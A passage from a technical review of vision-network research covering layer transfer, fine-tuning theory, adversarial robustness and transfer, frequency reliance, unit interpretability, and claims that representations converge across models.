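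If attacks exploit only directions unrelated to the classes, it is harder to explain how a network in the relabelling experiment could learn to recognise real cats from perturbed photographs of other things. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test this. Their suggestion is plausible for related classes, because Stevinson and colleagues found that classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had overlapping directions. A perturbation that exploits such an overlap could also carry real information about the target class.

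Researchers disagree about whether fragility comes from the data or the network. Ilyas and colleagues define a fragile pattern without reference to how any network represents it. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps with. Their synthetic task supports this, since networks with enough dimensions resisted every attack and narrower ones did not. But Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust by changing only the training images. Neither cause alone explains both results, unless removing fragile patterns also leaves a network with fewer features to pack into its layers. Measuring the overlap between directions in networks trained on the altered images would test that.

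The most direct test would change the overlap between features in an ordinary image classifier, keep its accuracy the same and measure its robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for controlling superposition in real networks. Narrowing the layer before the classifier increases overlap, but in Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformers it also reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 59%. Bereska and colleagues propose constraining superposition through the architecture and measuring the change in robustness.

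## Moving layers from one task to another

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) transferred frozen layers at every depth of a network to find where its features become specific to the original task.

### Copying the first n layers

Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. For every $n$ from 1 to 7, they then built new networks for task B:

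- In the transfer networks, the first $n$ layers came from network A and stayed frozen. The remaining layers started from random weights and trained on B.
- The control networks were the same, except that the frozen layers came from network B itself.
- In a second version of both, the copied layers continued to learn.

The upper layers of a frozen control could in principle return to their old weights and match the original network. If they do worse, the frozen layers can't be missing anything, so training must have failed to find a solution that exists. With $a_B$ for the original network's accuracy, $a_{BnB}$ for the control's and $a_{AnB}$ for the transfer network's, the total loss splits into two parts:

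$$a_B - a_{AnB} = (a_B - a_{BnB}) + (a_{BnB} - a_{AnB}).$$

The first part is the cost of cutting the network in two, and the second is the cost of using features learned for A.

The original networks classified 62.5% of images correctly. Layers 1 and 2 moved from A to B with almost no loss of accuracy. With three to five copied layers, accuracy fell, mostly because of the cut, since the control lost accuracy too. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in a way the upper layers could not relearn alone. With six or seven copied layers, the control's accuracy nearly recovered, and most of the loss came from features specific to A.

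Accuracy also fell more when the tasks were less alike. Copying all seven layers lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the two tasks were random halves of ImageNet, but by 25 points when one task was man-made objects and the other was natural ones. Even layers copied between these dissimilar tasks worked better than random frozen layers.

Fine-tuning removed both kinds of loss. Networks that started with layers from A and then had all their layers trained on B outperformed networks trained only on B, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. The fine-tuned controls were trained for just as long without a comparable gain, so the benefit must come from having learned from A's images.

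### Do deep layers have to be specific?

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, dispute the common conclusion that filters become more specialised with depth. They repeated the man-made and natural split with ConvNeXt Tiny, a depthwise-separable network, and found no loss of accuracy at any depth. With all its spatial filters copied from the man-made task, the network scored 86.9% on natural classes, the same as after ordinary training. Shuffling the filters between layers lowered this only to 86.2%.

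However, they copied only the spatial filters and let the network relearn how to mix channels at every depth, whereas Yosinski and colleagues had frozen both. In the earlier 96-channel example, freezing the spatial filters fixes only about a third of the layer's weights. Networks can also do well with random frozen spatial filters, so we can learn little from this result about what a whole deep layer has learned. The copied filters do seem to help when data is scarce. On about 4,000 pet photographs, a smaller ConvNeXt scored 52.4% with frozen filters from an earlier run on the same photographs and 61.9% with filters learned from photographs of food.

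Babaiee and colleagues also froze the channel-mixing layers. The table shows the self-transfer controls, in which the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same data.

| Data | Ordinary training | Own spatial filters frozen | Own mixing layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 87.6% | 87.3% | 63.6% |
| Sketches | 66.6% | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 87.7% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 80.4% | 82.7% | 70.5% |
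| Pets | 36.3% | 52.4% | 43.6% |
| Flowers | 66.0% | 69.1% | 57.0% |

Freezing the mixing layers hurt performance more than freezing the spatial filters on all six collections, even though the frozen weights came from the same task. This points to co-adaptation if interpreted in the same way as the 2014 controls. Babaiee and colleagues accept that the result doesn't establish whether mixing layers are specialised. Guth and Ménard's finding that channel weights depend on the training labels suggests that mixing layers are at least partly specialised.

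So the results for spatial filters don't contradict Yosinski and colleagues. Results from ordinary ResNets are a more direct challenge, because copying a layer in these networks copies both parts. With all 49 convolutional layers frozen, a ResNet-50 moved from man-made to natural classes kept 92.5% of its accuracy. The 2014 network lost 25 points, so it kept at most 75%. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less than ResNet-50. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if depth caused specialisation, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it. But ResNet-50's last stage is also four times as wide as that of the two smaller networks, which gives a new classifier more features to use. Deep layers can therefore be transferred without the severe loss seen in 2014, but we can't tell from this comparison whether depth, width or training made the difference.

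They also reversed the experiment on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the output end and retraining the early ones. Interpreted the same way, the results would imply that late layers are general and early ones specific. This is a good objection to inferring specificity from the number of frozen layers alone. It weakens the 2014 result for layers 6 and 7 less, because the control there had just as many frozen layers and lost very little accuracy.

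### What the copied weights contribute

Fine-tuning is the more common way to use a pretrained network, and its benefits need not come from reused features. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested fine-tuning on medical images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. One task was to detect eye disease from about 200,000 photographs of the retina. The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one.

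Pretraining on ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's AUC only slightly, from 96.4% to 96.7%, and barely helped a family of smaller networks. With 5,000 training images, pretraining raised the ResNet-50's AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%, but one of the smaller networks reached 93.6% without it. On chest X-rays, pretraining helped with some diagnoses and hurt with others.

Raghu and colleagues compared activations before and after training, looking for layers in which pretrained networks stayed closer to their starting point than randomly initialised ones did. Similarity alone wouldn't show reuse, because the lowest layers of large networks changed little even when they started from random weights. The comparison suggested that the pretrained networks reused features mainly in their lowest two layers or stages. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) also reports strong reuse in early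 layers, for networks with few built-in assumptions about images.

Raghu and colleagues then kept only the scale of the pretrained weights and discarded the features. Training still converged much faster than from an ordinary random start. The scale therefore explains part of the speedup, but this result is not evidence that scale improves final accuracy.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the new task's images into blocks and shuffled them to separate the effect of features from simpler influences. Smaller blocks destroy more of the shapes that a pretrained network could recognise. Single-pixel blocks preserve only the collection of pixel values.

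On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the shuffled image blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from reused features, but on rough line drawings it did not shrink consistently. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly at every block size, while networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the images. The scale of the pretrained weights could also account for some of it, since shuffling the images doesn't change that scale.

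Yu and Guth (2026) show in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* that pretraining can speed up learning even when it uses no natural images. They pretrained a small convolutional network on images of random pixels with random labels, then had it memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images. For some lengths of pretraining, an epoch (one pass through the data) on random pixels saved more than one epoch on the CIFAR-10 task.

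They then reset parts of the pretrained network to their initial values. In a similar experiment, where both tasks used CIFAR-10 images with random labels, pretraining had increased the final layer's weights 23.7-fold. Keeping only this layer sped up later learning, but the benefit disappeared when they scaled its weights back to their original size. Keeping only the convolutional layers also helped, and rescaling those made no difference. Yu and Guth kept part of this benefit by preserving only the covariances of the convolutional weights. Guth and colleagues had built working random networks from the same statistics.

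This doesn't fully explain the medical results. Transfer to a new set of classes normally replaces the final layer, where Yu and Guth found the effect of scale. They also used one small architecture and measured only how quickly it memorised, not its accuracy on new images.

### One region of the loss surface

Neyshabur and colleagues also studied where fine-tuning ends up. For two trained networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they measured the accuracy of networks with weights

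$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

A two-weight network, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, shows why such a mixture can fail. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give $f(x) = x$, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. If two copies instead start from (1, 1) and learn $f(x) = 1.2x$, one might end at (1.2, 1) and the other at (1, 1.2). Their average, (1.1, 1.1), gives $1.21x$, which is nearly right.

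Real networks behaved similarly. Accuracy generally stayed high when the weights of two fine-tuned copies were mixed in any proportion, and some mixtures did slightly better than either copy. Accuracy dropped sharply when the mixed networks had been trained from scratch, even if both had started from the same random weights. On photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 193, compared with 815 for two trained from scratch. The fine-tuned copies also made similar mistakes.

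These results fit the 2014 finding that the effect of the first task persists through long retraining, but they don't explain why the region around the pretrained weights is good. Some evidence suggests that the gains in speed and accuracy have partly separate causes. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from earlier stages of pretraining, the gain in speed levelled off after about 10 epochs, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60.

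### Pretrained recurrent networks

Language researchers adopted the same approach a few years later. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) trained a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia. They continued this training on text from the target task, then added a small classifier and trained it with labelled examples.

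The main danger was that fine-tuning would erase what the network had learned about language. Howard and Ruder, citing Yosinski and colleagues, assumed that the last layer was the least general, so they trained only that layer for one epoch. They then unfroze the layer below it and continued downwards until all the layers were learning. They also set each layer's learning rate to that of the layer above divided by 2.6.

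The method reduced errors by 18–24% on most of six classification datasets. With 100 labelled film reviews, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on ten times as many, or a hundred times as many when it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews. These results don't establish that lower LSTM layers are more general, because changing them slowly would limit forgetting even if all the layers were equally general.

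Transformers soon took over this role. *Evaluating Language Model Finetuning Techniques for Low-resource Languages* (2019) compared the LSTM method with BERT, a pretrained transformer, fine-tuned for only three epochs. Some LSTM techniques carried over. For example, *Large Scale Legal Text Classification Using Transformer Models* (2020) used gradual unfreezing with transformers.

### A theory of when old features help

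Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, analyse a model simple enough that they can predict when pretraining helps and when it hurts. Each input $x$ is a random vector of $d$ numbers. The correct output is $\beta_s\cdot x$ in the source task and $\beta_t\cdot x$ in the target task, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$ are unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ to each other. The network has several layers but no nonlinearity.

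If pretraining starts from very small weights and has unlimited data, the hidden layers provably end up representing only one direction, $\beta_s$. A new final layer on top of these frozen layers can only rescale that direction. The best rescaling is $\cos\theta\,\beta_s$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ however much target data there is.

Now suppose there are $n$ target examples without noise, where $n$ is less than $d$, and let $\gamma = n/d$. A network trained from scratch learns only the part of $\beta_t$ that lies in the $n$ directions its examples cover, so on average it misses a share $1-\gamma$. Fine-tuning starts from $\beta_s$ instead of zero and corrects the difference $\beta_t-\beta_s$ in the same directions. The expected errors are

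$$E_{\text{scratch}} = 1-\gamma, \qquad E_{\text{frozen}} \approx \sin^2\theta, \qquad E_{\text{fine-tuned}} = 2(1-\gamma)(1-\cos\theta).$$

With 1,000 dimensions and an angle of 45 degrees, this gives:

| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen layers | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Frozen layers help only while $\gamma$ is below $\cos^2\theta$, which here means fewer than 500 examples. Fine-tuning helps if the angle $\theta$ is below 60 degrees and hurts if it is above that, until there are enough examples to determine the answer completely. After that, pretraining makes no difference.

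Tahir and colleagues tested the frozen case on two-layer ReLU networks. They created a source task by deleting some of the hidden units that defined the target task, so pretraining could not teach the missing features. They then used a measured learning curve for training from scratch to predict the amount of data at which pretraining would become harmful. The predictions became more accurate as the number of examples grew.

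The theory matches several of the experiments. Transferring frozen layers reduced accuracy more between man-made and natural classes than between random halves of ImageNet, as expected if the angle is larger. Raghu and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained more from pretraining when it was fine-tuned on 5,000 images than on 200,000. The benefit of fine-tuning on 645,000 images is also compatible with the theory if that was still too little data to determine the network's weights.

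The theory doesn't account for co-adaptation. If the two tasks are identical, $\theta$ is zero and the theory predicts no loss from freezing, but the 2014 controls lost accuracy. In the theory, the only new layer is linear, and training can always find its best weights. A real network has to retrain several nonlinear layers on top of the frozen ones, and training may not find their best weights. The theory also predicts only the final error, so it doesn't address the gains in speed.

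Pretraining can also hurt when the two tasks share only a weak signal. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this in a two-layer convolutional network that inherits a fraction of its filters from another network. The inherited weights can be so large that they amplify noise in the new task more than they help with the signal. The theory predicts that transfer improves with more source data. In one test on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 classifying 20 classes had an accuracy of 68.4% without transfer, 71.0% with parameters from a network trained on 40 other classes, and 80.4% with parameters from one trained on 80 other classes. The additional classes added variety as well as images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

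### Which distinctions a new task needs

A single angle can't describe most pairs of tasks. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) define what a representation must contain by the set of future tasks. It must distinguish any two inputs that need different answers in at least one of those tasks. For example, a network that learns to recognise cats could give black cats and white cats identical activations without losing any accuracy, but no later layer could then recover the fur colour.

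A network can perform well on its first task without learning a representation that is reusable for others. Meng and colleagues compared pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. In each pair, one network had an extra training objective to preserve distinctions that later tasks would need. Performance on the original task differed by 0.004 on average, but the networks with the extra objective scored 0.17 higher on new tasks with few labelled examples. In a separate test on tasks held out from training, the advantage was again 0.17 with few examples, but with all the available labels it fell to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

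## Comparing many networks: accuracy, robustness, transfer and readability

Researchers have compared many trained networks to see how accuracy, robustness, transfer and how easily people can interpret the units are related. Moving layers between a few networks can't show which properties usually accompany good transfer.

### Does ImageNet accuracy predict transfer?

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets. To compare easy datasets with hard ones, they converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to 93.1%, because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5.

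ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average accuracy on the new tasks when the networks were frozen and given a new linear classifier, and 0.96 when they were fine-tuned. When the same architectures were trained from scratch on the new tasks, the correlation was 0.55 overall, but 0.86 on the larger datasets. Architectures that do well on ImageNet therefore also do well on other tasks to some extent, even without their ImageNet weights.

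The figure of 0.99 depended on retraining every network with the same settings. With developers' published weights, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced this to four settings common in Inception networks, including dropout, which silences random units during training, and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain answers. The settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they lowered transfer from frozen networks by about as much as the gap between the worst and best ImageNet networks. Their effect was much smaller with fine-tuning, which can repair the representation.

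The averages over 12 collections also don't show that pretraining hardly mattered on some tasks. Fine-tuning Inception v4 gave 93.3% accuracy on car models, compared with 92.7% for training from scratch, and 89.0% on aircraft, compared with 88.8%. On average, though, pretrained networks needed only about a seventeenth as many training steps as networks trained from scratch to get close to their best accuracy.

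Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 collections came from the web, as ImageNet did. They fine-tuned 19 networks on six collections assembled for practical purposes. The table covers the networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, and each task's score runs from 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
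|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with a similar range of ImageNet accuracy, so a narrow range alone can't explain the weaker correlations. But they averaged over 12 tasks, which cancels much of the noise, while each correlation in the table comes from one task.

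Results from a public competition suggest that the networks still had room to improve on eye disease, so the flat trend there probably doesn't mean they had reached the best possible score. The winning entry, which combined several models and used extra data, scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians' labels. Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with more data and more varied training images, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. A better ImageNet architecture didn't provide the missing improvement. The satellite images had no competition for comparison, so a ceiling is harder to rule out there.

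### Robust networks as a starting point

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that adversarial training often improves transfer, even though it lowers ImageNet accuracy and should therefore make transfer worse according to Kornblith and colleagues' results. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets on 12 tasks. Six of these appear below, with the average of all 12.

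| Task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

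The average gain is about 5 points with frozen layers but less than 1 point with fine-tuning. The two CIFAR tasks account for more than half of the gain with frozen layers, which falls to 2.7 points without them. Salman and colleagues chose the best perturbation limit for each task, which gave the robust networks an extra setting to tune. They measured the final accuracies on separate runs, so the gains don't come only from selecting the luckiest of many runs.

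The best L2 limit was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other tasks. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet size adds no fine detail. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the other tasks behaved almost exactly like CIFAR. Strong adversarial training therefore seems to suit tasks whose images have little fine detail.

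Among equally robust networks, higher ImageNet accuracy still tends to mean better transfer. For six architectures trained with a perturbation limit of 3, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 79% for ordinary networks. But a robust network with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10, higher than the 97.5% reached by an ordinary network with 77.3% on ImageNet. Plotting robust and ordinary networks together would therefore hide the relation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy within each group.

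*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) reached similar conclusions from 14,400 networks, each fine-tuned from one of four ResNet-50s. The robust networks' advantage was greatest when the new task had few images, and on the tasks least like ImageNet, which were house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters.

Transfer results depend on how the robust network was trained. Utrera and colleagues' best source network was trained against L2 perturbations. They cite work by Shafahi and colleagues in which a network trained against L∞ perturbations did worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than an ordinary one. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) describes conditions in which robustness and transfer are negatively correlated. It proposes that transfer benefits from regularisation, meaning any constraint that stops the reused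 layers from fitting the first task too closely. Adversarial training would then be one of several ways to regularise.

### Reconstructions and gradients that people recognise

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested how much a representation reveals about an image. Let $R(x)$ be the activations of the layer before the classifier. Starting from a source photograph $x_1$, they searched for the change that makes its representation match that of a target $x_2$:

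$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the search succeeded, but the changed image often still looked like the source, so two images could look entirely different and have nearly the same representation. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the changed image resembled the target, even for objects from classes the network had never seen. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same procedure to build their supposedly robust training images.

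This goes beyond robustness to small changes. Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the source, and the robust network's representation came close to the target's only when the limit was much larger than any perturbation used in training. Activation maximisation also produced recognisable pictures for the robust network without the extra constraints that ordinary networks need. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, later trained a simple generator to turn robust representations back into images, and reported better reconstructions than from standard representations.

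Gradients show a similar contrast. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) reports that the loss gradient of an adversarially trained network follows edges and other visible features of the image. The earlier example with one broad and one faint value suggests why. The most accurate classifier in that example relies mostly on the faint value, so its gradient points almost entirely along something people would barely see. Training against large enough shifts in the faint value makes the classifier ignore it, and the gradient then points along the broad value.

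*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that most of the evidence that robust networks process images as people do consists of pictures. Confirming the resemblance would take experiments with human subjects. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used an automatic measure of perceptual similarity to compare networks' gradients with a reference computed from a separate model of the images. On CIFAR-10, similarity to the reference rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined.

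*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) reversed the experiment by training classifiers directly to have gradients that align with human perception. These classifiers became significantly more robust, so meaningful gradients are not just a side effect of adversarial training.

### Reliance on low image frequencies

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies networks use by testing them on hybrid images. Each hybrid combines the frequencies of one photograph below a cutoff with those of another above it. As the cutoff rises, the first photograph contributes more, and at some point the network becomes as likely to name its class as the other's. If this happens at a low cutoff, low frequencies strongly influence the network's answer.

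An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on grey CIFAR-10 images switched at 0.528 of the highest frequency along an image axis. A second one, which Li and colleagues also trained to match the similarities between images in recordings from a mouse's visual cortex, switched at 0.371. The first photograph therefore had to supply about 22% of the components in the frequency plane for the ordinary network and 11% for the second. The smallest L∞ perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label averaged 1.34/255 for the ordinary network and 3.09/255 for the one trained on mouse data.

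They found the same low-frequency preference in seven CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks and two trained to withstand corruptions such as noise. Successful attacks on these networks also contained lower frequencies than attacks on six ordinary ones, which agrees with Maiya and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that units in robust networks, when tested with Gabor patterns, preferred frequencies closer to those of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex than units in ordinary networks did.

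To test whether a preference for low frequencies contributes to robustness, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10. This network was also more robust than ordinary ones, even though the attacks could pass gradients through the blur. The defence works by forcing the attacker to use larger, low-frequency changes, which are still possible.

There are two exceptions. Training a network to predict a monkey's neural responses raised the average attack size from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255 but hardly changed the frequencies of successful attacks. On ImageNet, two adversarially trained networks relied more on low frequencies than an ordinary one but did worse on corrupted images. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks' accuracy on clean images was too low. Too much blur also reduced accuracy on corrupted images, so a preference for low frequencies helps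 only up to a point.

### Are larger or more accurate networks easier to read?

Larger networks have more units, so they might need less superposition and have units with clearer roles. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people predict which of two photographs activates a unit more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks.

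The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images, others on 400 million. Their ImageNet accuracies ran from about 60% to 85%, but people's scores stayed near 80% when photographs served as references, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the ConvNeXt and a vision transformer were harder. Networks whose decisions resembled people's were not more readable either.

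With synthetic reference images, people did significantly better on an adversarially trained (robust) ResNet-50 than on any other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs still helped far more than synthetic images, and with photographs most differences between networks were not significant. The robust network's clearer synthetic images are therefore weak evidence that its units have simpler roles.

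Researchers had developed most visualisation methods on GoogLeNet, so the synthetic condition could favour it. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the main parameters separately for each network. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because they took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layer of each block and other convolutional networks' units from a wider choice of layers. The scores are also for the easiest version of the task, and they dropped sharply when the team used photographs from less extreme parts of a unit's range.

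Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with an automated score that correlates well with the participants' answers. Brendel Group's companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that the score reproduces the human ranking of networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures for how clear a unit's theme is and how many unrelated themes it has, and checks them against people's judgements. Such scores make it possible to train networks for readability. But a network trained this way could score well without being easier for people to read, so people would have to test it again.

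### Are representations converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Its evidence includes the finding that as vision and language models get larger, their measures of which items are similar match more closely.

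Their argument for why this might happen starts from how often events occur together. In the idealised version that *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes, a network represents events $a$ and $b$ by vectors whose dot product equals

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If dogs are in 10% of scenes, leashes in 10% and both in 5%, the ratio is 5 and the dot product is about 1.6. Complete photographic and written records of the scenes would give the same ratio, so networks trained on either record could end up with the same geometry. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so the ratios may not match.

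The main measure of agreement, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of $n$ items in both networks and calculates the average share that they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, the photograph contributes 0.3 to the measure. The measure does not account for how far away the neighbours are.

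*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores rise with network size even without real agreement. Suppose two networks assign every image an independent random vector. In a space with enough dimensions, all these vectors are about equally far apart, so the distances in one network nearly match those in the other even though the vectors are unrelated. Depth can also inflate scores when researchers report the best match between any two layers, because a pair of 12-layer networks offers 144 chances of a good match and a pair of 48-layer networks offers 2,304.

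Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling how items were paired between the two networks and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. Agreement about neighbours remained significant across images and text, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), neighbour-based measures also still rose with scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that in Huh and colleagues' original results, better performance went with greater similarity only on the neighbour measure.

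Even agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which agreement between vision and language models fell sharply as the number of test items grew while $k$, the number of neighbours compared, stayed fixed, but held steady when $k$ grew in proportion. In a small collection, a dog's ten nearest neighbours might be the only other dogs, and any network that recognises dogs will find them. If there were thousands of dogs, two networks would have to agree on which ten are closest.

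Two networks can also have similar neighbours for different reasons. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores don't establish what a representation is about, and that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. If fish always appear in water, a network that groups photographs by animal and one that groups them by background would share many neighbours. Removing the water from the images would reveal the difference, which a similarity score on the original images would miss. The surviving evidence therefore supports the claim that larger models increasingly place the same items close together, which is narrower than Huh and colleagues' claim.

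### Causes that these comparisons leave mixed together

Networks in a comparison are often related, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated networks would. Most of the 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared came from five families: Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation would have to exceed 0.50 with 16 independent networks, or 0.88 with five. The correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 exceed both thresholds, but the 0.55 for training from scratch exceeds only the lower one.

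Shared data is harder to correct for. Kornblith and colleagues' networks all learned from ImageNet and were tested on images from similar sources. The strong correlation could therefore reflect what web photographs have in common as well as the general quality of the representations, and the weaker results on practical tasks are consistent with this. Vision and language models may likewise agree partly because both learn from what people choose to post online. Training many networks on deliberately different data would test the effect of shared data, but few groups can afford to do this with large models.

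Adversarial training affects a network's robustness, accuracy, gradients and frequency use. Other experiments in this report found that it also changes the width of the frequency band and the number of effective features. Any of these changes could explain better transfer. Salman and colleagues partly tested whether reduced reliance on texture explains it. They used a network trained on images whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings. This network transferred worse than the adversarially trained one on every task they considered, so training against texture isn't enough to reproduce the benefit.

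Researchers could test frequency use in the same way by pretraining one network on blurred ImageNet photographs and another adversarially, then comparing how well they transfer at equal ImageNet accuracy. If the network trained on blurred photographs did as well on CIFAR-10 as the adversarially trained one, robustness itself would not be needed to explain the largest gains.
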